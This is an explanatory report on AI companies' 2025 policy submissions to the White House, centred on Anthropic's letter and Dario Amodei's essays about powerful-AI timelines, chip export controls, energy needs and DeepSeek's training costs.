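# AI companies' policy submissions and chief executives' essays forecasting powerful AI within a few years

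## The White House request for comments and the release of DeepSeek R1

In early 2025 the main American AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sent the US government recommendations for AI policy. Several of the companies predicted that AI systems at least as capable as human experts would arrive within a few years, and argued that the government should act before then. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, also published essays about where AI was heading and how soon. Critics responded that such forecasts were a weak basis for policy, and some suspected that they served the companies' business interests.

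The companies wrote their letters in response to a White House request for comments. On 23 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, in which he made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan to that end (Federal Register, 2025). He also told them to review everything that federal agencies had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which he had revoked on his first day in office, so that agencies could suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with the new policy.

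Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out its working at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The company put the model online for anyone to copy, alter or sell. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) to use R1 on DeepSeek's own computers.

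On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, the share price of Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI companies use, fell 17%. The fall wiped out close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US corporate history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could match the best American models cheaply, nobody would need so many expensive chips. Their fear drew on DeepSeek's statement that it had built a model in two months for less than $6 million, though that model was one it had released in December, not R1. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor thought the opposite, that progress in AI would make the industry want more computing power. Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% the next day, according to UTS's *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock*, recovering a little over two-fifths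 of the fall. Amodei discussed in his essays what DeepSeek's models really cost and what they implied for American limits on chip sales.

Trump quickly called DeepSeek's advance a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that a cheaper way of building AI could be "a positive", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had picked as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that R1 showed "the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's order. Sacks, whose office was one of the three that Trump had put in charge of the action plan, was thus already treating R1 as a case for lighter regulation ten days before the government requested comments on the plan.

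### What a comment was worth

*Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (National Science Foundation, 2025) appeared on 6 February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A request for information, or RFI, is a notice in which a US agency invites public comment. Anyone could submit up to 15 pages by 15 March. That gave companies 37 days, though the White House later called it a "seven-week span".

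According to the notice, the plan was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. The notice listed twenty suggested topics, including chips, energy, open-source models, copyright, procurement and export controls. None concerned when AI would reach any particular level of ability, so companies that gave a date in their letters did so without being asked.

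A comment of this kind has almost no legal weight. An agency proposing a binding regulation must normally publish a draft and take comments on it, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the agency "must consider and respond to significant comments" (quoted in Federal Register, 2021). An RFI comes earlier and creates no such duty. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (ACUS, 2018) that agencies generally use RFIs while they are still deciding whether to act and what general approach to take. OSTP promised only to take comments "into consideration", and no regulation had to follow. The action plan was to be an advisory document without force of law, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out in *AI in every home* after the plan came out in July.

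The notice required each respondent to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the text "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a company's proposal into the plan without citing it. This makes the companies' influence harder to trace, because where a passage in the plan resembles a letter, no footnote shows whether one came from the other.

The law firm Mintz reported the first public count, 8,755 comments, on 21 March in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (Mintz, 2025). Some respondents had already released their own letters. OSTP published the full set on 24 April, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. By then the official total was 10,068, excluding duplicates and off-topic messages, according to the page that NITRD, the government's computing research office, set up for the responses.

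Very few of these resembled the companies' letters. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the submissions and published the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (IFP, 2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of them, about 93%. Around 95% of those individuals wrote about AI and copyright, many of them worried for artists, and more than nine in ten of their comments were very short and hostile. IFP extracted 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. Only 194 of the recommendations concerned export controls, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure such as power and data centres. IFP also found that the developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad, and avoided civil rights, ethics and evidence of risks. This describes the group as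 a whole, but Anthropic did ask the government to test new models for dangerous abilities.

### The rules in dispute

Much of the argument is about chips, because developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised processors. The computing power these provide is called *compute*, and developers had found that models improved fairly predictably with more compute and data. American companies design the best of these chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has tried to keep them out of China with export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a licence for them.

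Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia redesigned its chips as the department tightened the controls. When the department restricted the H100, then Nvidia's flagship, the company made a version for China called the H800, with links between chips that were a third slower. DeepSeek trained on H800s. The department restricted the H800 as well in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, another modified H100. The H20 has fewer processing cores, which makes it poor for training, but its fast memory suits it to *inference*, the running of a finished model. Inference was becoming more important at the time because reasoning models such as R1 do a great deal of computing for each answer.

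In early 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China, and several respondents to the RFI wanted the government to stop these sales. The government restricted them within a month of the RFI's deadline. Nvidia (2025) reported to investors that officials told it on 9 April that it needed a licence for such sales, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The officials said they were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

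A separate quarrel concerned the rest of the world. Chinese firms could buy chips through third countries or rent computing power there, and in its last week in office the Biden administration tried to close that route with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, laid out in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025):

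| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced US chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, the Gulf states and almost two dozen NATO members | A national cap, with exemptions for approved companies |
| 3 | Adversaries, including China and Russia | Effectively none |

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) estimates that the cap for a tier 2 country was roughly 50,000 H100s over the three years to 2027. A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. H20s did not count towards the cap because it applied only to chips above a set level of processing power. Large American cloud companies could get a general permit to build in most tier 2 countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any single tier 2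 country.

Companies had taken sides on the diffusion rule before R1 was released. Carnegie Endowment reported in mid-January that Nvidia and Oracle were lobbying hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea", while Amodei had praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. DeepSeek's success gave both sides new material for their arguments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, exporters had 120 days from publication, until mid-May, to comply. The March letters therefore had some purpose, because the new administration could still change or drop the rule before then.

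Three other items recur in the letters, and Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, compared what the respondents asked for on each:

- **The AI Safety Institute** was a small body in the Commerce Department that tested AI models with their makers' consent. The Biden administration had set it up, and under Trump its future was uncertain. Anthropic wanted it kept and strengthened; OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact between AI companies and the government.
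- **Preemption** means that federal law overrides state law. State legislatures were writing their own AI rules, and OpenAI and Google both wanted Washington to replace this patchwork.
- **Fair use** is the part of American copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. AI companies held that it covered the training of models on copyrighted text and images. Many publishers and artists disagreed, and some had gone to court.

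The White House could not grant all of these requests by itself. The Commerce Department, which answers to the president, handled export controls and the AI Safety Institute. But preemption generally requires an act of Congress, and courts decide what counts as fair use unless Congress changes the statute. On preemption and copyright, the action plan could offer at most political support.

### What the companies sold and needed

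OpenAI sold subscriptions to ChatGPT and paid access to its models. It needed more data centres than it could finance alone, and in January it had announced the $500 billion Stargate project with the Japanese investor SoftBank to build them.

Anthropic sold access to Claude, largely to businesses and software developers. It rented its computing power from Amazon and Google, which were also investors in the company, and needed much more.

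Google earned most of its money from advertising but also sold cloud computing and its Gemini models. It designed its own AI chips, so it depended less on Nvidia than its rivals did, but it needed to be able to build data centres abroad.

Meta also made most of its money from advertising, and it let others download and adapt its Llama models for free. It had just raised its planned capital spending to $65 billion, and it needed the government not to restrict openly released models.

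Nvidia sold chips to all of these companies. It needed foreign customers, including Chinese ones, and it lost sales every time the export rules tightened.

### Powerful AI, AGI and the importance of a date

Anthropic and OpenAI used different terms for the AI they forecast. Anthropic wrote of *powerful AI*, which it described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, use any digital interface a person can use, and control physical equipment through it. OpenAI wrote of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but its letter did not define the term. Forecast dates for powerful AI and AGI may therefore refer to different events, and only Anthropic gave much detail to check a forecast against.

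People in the field call such a forecast a *timeline*. It matters to officials because most of the measures in the letters take years to work or become less effective after some years. Export controls are the clearest example. They delay China, but the Carnegie Endowment warned that American leverage may shrink once China can make advanced chips in quantity. An official who expects AGI in 2027 will think the controls cover the years that matter, while one who expects it in 2045 will think they lose sales and irritate allies for a delay that China has ample time to make up. Power stations and transmission lines are less useful if AGI comes soon, since a line that opens in 2032 won't help in a contest that ends in 2028.

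That reasoning assumes the contest has an end. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says this assumption is common in national security circles, where people picture a sprint between the United States and China that the first country to build AGI will win, probably within a few years. The paper rejects that picture and likens the competition to a marathon in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy and institutions. On that view, knowing the exact year a laboratory will reach AGI would do little to help an official decide what to do.

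## Anthropic's letter forecasting powerful AI by 2027

Anthropic sent its ten-page response to the White House on 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline, and published it the same day. "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration," Anthropic (2025) wrote on the first page, and it urged the government to treat the technology as a critical national asset. For national security, it asked for government testing of AI models, tighter export controls and help in protecting AI companies from theft. For prosperity, it asked for much more electricity, wider use of AI in federal agencies and better economic statistics.

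### A country of geniuses

In the letter, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would match or surpass the intellect of Nobel Prize winners in fields including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It would also be able to use any digital interface, work alone for long stretches, and control physical equipment. Anthropic compared such a system to "a highly capable employee" who asks for clarification when necessary.

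Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* summed up such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Anthropic reused in the letter. His own definition, which he reprinted in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, includes two properties that the letter omits. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or together on one.

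These omissions matter because it takes many copies of a model to make a country of geniuses. A single model as good as a Nobel laureate would be like having one more laureate, but millions of fast copies could outnumber the world's scientists. An official who read only the letter would have had little idea why Anthropic expected such large effects.

Anthropic's letter also set a slightly lower bar for powerful AI than Amodei had, requiring only that a model match Nobel Prize winners. Amodei's definition required a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" that could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and do computer work better than the most capable people alive.

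### How firm the date was

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so "during this Administration" allowed almost four years. On the second page, Anthropic made a weaker claim about an earlier date, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This was the earliest date the company thought likely, and powerful AI could arrive much later without contradicting the claim.

Anthropic dropped the hedge in its web summary of the letter, writing that "we expect" powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". This turned the letter's earliest date into the expected one and excluded most of 2027. The company attributed the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

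Amodei's essay does not forecast powerful AI by 2027. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might also "take much longer". He then set timing aside to discuss the five to ten years after its arrival. His main prediction was that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that period. At one point he imagined the results in place "7-12 years from now", which implies that powerful AI would arrive about two years after he wrote, in late 2026. He called that "an aggressive AI timeline". He mentioned 2027 in his definition of powerful AI, as the approximate date by which he expected computing clusters big enough to run millions of copies.

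Four days after sending the letter, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields in two, three or "maybe four years". He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident.

| Statement | Date | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | "could", but might take "much longer" |
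| Anthropic's letter, first page | By January 2029 | "will" |
| Anthropic's letter, second page | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could" |
| Anthropic's web summary | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, 10 March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70 or 80% confidence |

The web summary differs from the other statements, since its window closes about when Amodei's spoken range begins. His figures also don't support the "will" on the letter's first page, because they leave a 20 to 30% chance that he was wrong and his four years run slightly past the end of Trump's term. Together, his statements roughly support the forecast that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and would probably arrive by early 2029.

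The boldest version still got the most attention. *What AI companies want from Trump*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quoted the "we expect" sentence among the highlights of Anthropic's comment. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also quoted it and presented it as part of the recommendations to OSTP. The post takes "we expect" to mean a probability above 50% and "could" to mean a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. As far as Redwood Research knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official timeline for AGI.

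### The case for expecting it soon

Anthropic gave little evidence for the date in the letter. It cited "current research trajectories" and referred readers to Amodei's essay, which had set aside the question of timing. In the web summary, it added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, and Claude Code, its programming tool, were more capable and autonomous than earlier systems.

Amodei set out the reasoning more fully at the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2019 and 2020, when he worked at OpenAI, he and some colleagues noticed that models trained with more computing power and data got better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. Those models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. The group predicted that the trend would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. In 2019 the best models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and by 2025 they were writing software and bringing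 in billions of dollars. Amodei argued that if the trend continued for another two to four years, models would become as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners.

The record he described is a good reason to expect further improvement, but a weaker reason to expect a particular level of capability by a particular year. A scaling law relates a model's performance on things researchers can measure to the resources used to build it. Nobody had measured how much computing power a model needs to equal a Nobel laureate, so any estimate of that amount depended on judgement.

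One member of the audience asked what would happen if developers ran out of data around 2030. Amodei replied that reasoning models can learn partly from their own worked answers and so need less new data. In any case, two or three more years of the trend might be enough to reach "the genius level". He also named three things that could stop progress:

- A military conflict could cut off the supply of AI chips.
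- A fall in the stock market could leave AI companies unable to raise money.
- Learning from a model's own answers could turn out to work for fewer tasks than he hoped.

### Testing, and the evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic's argument for testing began with a shorter-term forecast of "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in areas that bear on biological weapons and cyberattacks. If that forecast was right, officials needed a way to find out what a new model could do before someone used it to cause harm.

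The company offered two pieces of evidence about biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British AI institutes. Anthropic also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording showed clearly malicious intent. But Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat to national security.

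Claude was becoming better at helping with weapons, and R1 already complied with requests for such help. Anthropic feared that a future model could be capable of helping, comply when asked, and be released on the internet for anyone to copy. That fear is reasonable, but the letter included no test scores, so officials could not tell from it how much Claude had improved or how far its help would get someone who actually tried to build a weapon.

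In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic would bring in stricter safeguards once a model could guide an unskilled person through work that otherwise takes something like a PhD in virology. The company's latest model had not reached that point, but he thought one might in 2025. In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* reported that the company had activated those safeguards as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4.

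In the letter, Anthropic asked the administration to take four steps:

- Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements with AI companies.
- Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and AI developers.
- Give the government access to classified computing facilities, both in the cloud and on its own premises, where it could test powerful models thoroughly.
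- Hire a team that understood both AI and national security.

Amodei cared more about the testing than about which institution did it. He told his audience that the AI Safety Institute was "probably misnamed" because it measured national security risk, and that Anthropic had no view on where the testing took place or what the body was called.

Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for critical national security risks only if evidence of such risks emerged. Officials would need staff and classified facilities to gather that evidence and judge whether the condition was met. With powerful AI perhaps two years away, they could not wait until the danger was obvious to start hiring and building. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, pointed out that government testing would change little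 for Anthropic, which had already submitted a model voluntarily in 2024.

Fifteen months later, in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "now the risks are clearly here." He said it was time to require testing by qualified third parties and to let the government block dangerous models. His main evidence was that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was skilled at cyberattacks. He said biological risks might soon follow.

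### Chips

Chip policy mattered because it could affect who was ahead when powerful AI arrived. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead, "even just a temporary one", partly by blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips. If powerful AI is two years off, a delay of a few years covers the period he thought decisive. He had also defended chip controls at length in an essay on DeepSeek. In the letter, Anthropic argued that the controls had already held China back and that the government should now close the gaps in them.

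The H20 was the most obvious gap. The chip was best at generating text, and Anthropic pointed out that this had become part of training too. Developers train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt is generated text, so a chip that runs models well also speeds up this stage of training. Anthropic added in July that no Chinese-made chip matched the speed of the H20's memory.

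The next request concerned smuggling. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic thought that smugglers could exploit this. Thirty buyers, each ordering just under the limit, could together import about 50,000 chips, as many as the national cap allowed over three years. Anthropic acknowledged that the exemption also served legitimate customers. It did not propose a new limit, but suggested that the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee work one out.

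Anthropic also proposed that countries at high risk of chip smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Each country would have to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The diffusion rule already offered such agreements and doubled the chip cap for countries that signed. Anthropic's proposal would have made them compulsory for high-risk countries hosting data centres of this size.

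The company asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It also wanted export restrictions on some *model weights*, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

These requests put Anthropic at odds with other technology companies. Microsoft had complained the week before that the diffusion rule "goes beyond what's needed", according to Jones. Anthropic's letter names the rule, and two of the requests build on it, although Jones reported that Anthropic had not cited it.

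### Fifty gigawatts by 2027

Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take a cluster of computers drawing about five gigawatts. Several companies would each need such a cluster, and running the finished models for customers would take more power. Anthropic therefore proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027.

That was a lot to build in under three years. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary posted on an online forum, put it at about 4% of the capacity of the entire US grid. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was about as much as the United States had added to the grid in 2024. By his estimate, AI would need half of the capacity the country added over the next two years.

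Anthropic's letter did not show how it got from five gigawatts to fifty. Anthropic filled in that step four months later, when it also changed the dates. *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the American AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, a year later than in the letter. In a summary of that report, Anthropic expected to need two gigawatts to train one of its advanced models in 2027 and five in 2028, whereas the letter had forecast a five-gigawatt cluster in 2027. It put the total for training frontier models in the United States at 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2028, about twice New York City's peak demand, and expected everyday use of the models to take at least as much. Together, those amounts come to between 40 and 50 gigawatts or more, roughly in line with the letter's total.

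To reach the target, Anthropic wanted faster permits for power plants and data centres and quicker approval of the transmission lines between them. It also suggested steering existing federal funds towards energy projects and opening federal land to power stations and data centres built side by side. The near date made these measures urgent, because a company that plans to train a model in 2027 needs the electricity by then.

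Anthropic warned that developers who could not find enough electricity at home might postpone research or build abroad. Some authoritarian governments were already offering cheap energy, and a model trained or stored in such a country would be easier to steal or hold hostage. In his talk, Amodei described a host country that might "abscond with a datacenter" and side with China. Anthropic wrote in its July summary that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in the previous year, while the United States had added several dozen.

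### Theft, federal offices and the economy

Anthropic also worried about theft within the United States, warning that the loss of even a single model could seriously damage the whole system of export controls. Frontier models are trained on chips that the United States withholds from China, so anyone who stole one would get the benefit of that computing without needing the chips to train it. Amodei added at the Council on Foreign Relations that some of his industry's most valuable secrets were "a few lines of code", worth $100 million each, and that spies might already be taking them.

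Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to warn each other of threats, and faster security clearances for the companies' staff. It also wanted the agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection. It proposed that NIST write security standards for the computers that train and run models, including how to keep the weights encrypted even while a model is running. The government could use contracts to reward companies that met higher standards. For the longer term, Anthropic proposed studying what security might be needed for models that act largely on their own.

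Anthropic proposed that the administration find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and supply AI to help, in effect giving each worker an AI assistant. It named tax processing, veterans' health care and the backlog of Social Security cases as areas where the public would notice a difference. It asked the White House budget office to work with Congress on funding and procurement rules, and encouraged the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to buy AI faster. Anthropic sold such assistants, which bears on the later question of commercial interest.

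Anthropic's economic requests look small compared with its forecast. It wrote that powerful AI would "fundamentally transform our economy" and expected larger effects to begin to appear in 2025. It asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to two existing surveys, one of how Americans spend their time and one of businesses. It also asked for the White House to track how investment in computing power related to growth and to work with Congress on how AI might change the tax base. Anthropic had begun collecting its own data in February with its Economic Index, which matches how people use Claude to the government's list of occupational tasks.

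Four days later, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the economic worries were "just as existential" as those about national security, and that they would eventually raise questions about taxes and the distribution of wealth. For now, he thought it was best to measure the economic effects. He also said the government might have to speed up drug approvals to keep pace with AI's discoveries, a proposal Anthropic had not made in the letter.

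Transformer described the steps Anthropic proposed against AI's risks as "nothing particularly stringent". Amodei came close to agreeing in June 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on export controls, transparency and data on jobs because policymakers who judged AI by what it could do at the time saw little reason to go further. He called those measures "not enough" but said they had "felt like all that was possible".

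## Dario Amodei's essays on DeepSeek and chip exports

Amodei had argued for tighter chip controls under his own name twice before Anthropic sent its letter. The first piece, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, written with Matt Pottinger, appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

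Amodei and his co-author wrote that by 2027 AI "will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most areas of science and engineering. They said it would finish work that takes people months or years, such as designing a weapon or curing a disease. Their only hedge on the date was the word "likely". Amodei had been more careful three months earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he allowed that powerful AI might take much longer.

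Amodei and Pottinger also used the date to explain why Trump's own term mattered. They argued that whoever made the most progress over the next four years would be far stronger for decades afterwards, because gains in AI build on one another.

Amodei and Pottinger wanted Trump to stop Chinese firms from getting round the chip controls, for example by setting up data centres abroad through shell companies. They said countries that China might use in this way should get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. They also said the government should track exported hardware and keep the largest data centres in the United States or with its closest partners. They welcomed Trump's promises of more energy and less regulation for data centres, and asked for a government assessment of the security threats from AI. Much of this reappeared in Anthropic's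 letter.

Amodei and Pottinger disputed sceptics' warnings that countries facing such conditions would buy Chinese chips instead. They argued that Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, were much weaker than Nvidia's, and that Huawei seemed unable to meet demand at home, since there was no notable cluster of its chips outside China. They quoted the head of ASML, the largest maker of chip-making equipment, who expected the American restrictions to leave China "10 to 15 years behind the West" in making advanced chips.

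DeepSeek released R1 two weeks later, which seemed to undercut the case for export controls. If a Chinese company could build a first-rate model cheaply despite the controls, perhaps they had failed, or perhaps chips mattered less than Amodei thought. He responded on 29 January with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". About half of the essay concerns the cost of training a model.

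### What DeepSeek's models cost

Amodei began with scaling laws, which he and his co-founders had helped to document at OpenAI. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He thought a tenfold increase in spending might be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

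The whole curve also shifts as researchers find ways to get the same result from less computing. Amodei calls the size of each saving a *compute multiplier*. A multiplier of 2 means that the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that the figure was now about 4, allowing for faster progress and better hardware.

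Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling", because companies spend savings from lower costs on better models. If a company in his example kept its budget at $100 million while costs fell fourfold, it would get what $400 million would have bought a year earlier, and its model would solve about 72% of the tasks instead of 60%. He also expected companies to keep raising their budgets, because a smarter model is worth so much more.

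Amodei's last point was that companies had changed what they were scaling. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly scaled up *pretraining*, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to put serious effort into a second stage, reinforcement learning that turns a pretrained model into a reasoning model. This produced large gains in mathematics, coding contests and similar tasks with easily checked answers. Nobody had yet spent much on the second stage, so raising its budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought a huge improvement, and for a short time any company with a good pretrained model could afford to make a good reasoning model. Amodei expected that to end as the leaders raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

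Amodei concluded that R1, the model that had frightened investors, was less impressive than V3, DeepSeek's pretrained model from December. DeepSeek had made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3, probably at very low cost, and had roughly matched OpenAI's o1. He considered V3 the real achievement because DeepSeek's engineers had found better ways to manage the key-value cache, where a model stores its work on earlier text while it writes. They had also further developed mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

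In a comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The reader pointed out that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1".

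Amodei then checked DeepSeek's reported $6 million for V3 against the trend in costs. His comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". The calculation goes as follows:

1. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train.
2. V3 was worse than Sonnet. Amodei put the shortfall at about 2x on the scaling curve, which means that half of Sonnet's budget would have been enough for a model as good as V3.
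3. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet without any unusual breakthrough.

If Sonnet's cost of "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was three to seven times cheaper. That is less than the eightfold reduction that would have been on trend, so Amodei judged that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

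The result depends on two numbers that he guessed, the yearly fall in costs and V3's shortfall in quality:

| Yearly fall in cost | V3's shortfall | Expected saving after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2x | 8x |
| 4x | None | 4x |
| 1.68x | 2x | 3.4x |

Only the assumptions in the top row put DeepSeek clearly behind the trend. A full year also overstates the gap, because by Amodei's own dates DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. The expected saving over that interval is 4.5x to 6.3x, which is close to what DeepSeek achieved. The evidence therefore supports "on trend" better than "probably not even that". It does refute the popular story that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

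The $6 million also covered only a single training run, not the research and failed attempts behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei couldn't confirm the report, but he estimated that so many chips would cost about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. DeepSeek's total spending, then, was not vastly lower than that of its American rivals.

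### From a million chips to one superpower or two

With the costs settled, Amodei turned to chip policy. His argument has five premises:

1. Making AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
2. Companies will most likely manage this in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will have enough chips by then.
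4. China will not be able to make comparable chips by then, so it will have to get them from abroad.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of them.

The controls therefore determine whether China also gets powerful AI. If China gets the chips, both it and the United States will have powerful AI, which Amodei called a "bipolar world". He doubted that this world would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a large industrial base. If China doesn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a time. In this "unipolar world", they might use their AI systems to build even better ones and so make a temporary lead last.

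The third premise, that several American companies would "definitely" have millions of chips, was bolder than it looks. By Amodei's own comparison, xAI's Colossus, one of the best-known clusters of the time, had 100,000 to 150,000, so he was counting on at least a sevenfold increase within three years. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production was becoming the tightest limit on AI companies' growth and expected this to last for at least another year (CNAS 2026). A shortage makes "definitely" too strong. It also gives the United States another reason to limit exports, since American companies could use the chips that China would otherwise buy.

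### How much time the controls buy

Amodei's figures suggest that the controls would delay a Chinese company by only a few years. If costs fall fourfold a year, the number of chips needed for a given level of ability should fall at a similar rate. If the first AI to surpass almost all humans takes a million chips in 2027, a rival could match it with about 250,000 chips in 2028, 60,000 in 2029 and 16,000 in 2030. Controls that held a Chinese company to the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had would therefore delay it by a little over two years, or by about three years if the first system had taken three million chips. The true delay would be somewhat longer, because part of the fourfold saving comes from newer chips that the controls keep out of China.

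Amodei gave a similar number himself. A week after the essay, Jordan Schneider (2025), who hosts the podcast *ChinaTalk*, interviewed him and raised several objections. The largest lead Amodei could imagine for the United States was "a couple of years". He thought even that would be very valuable, because a country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI systems safe and still be in the lead, whereas if the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind.

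Chips would still matter after China caught up in training, because each running copy of a model needs computing power. With a twentieth of America's chips, China could run roughly a twentieth as many copies of an equally good model.

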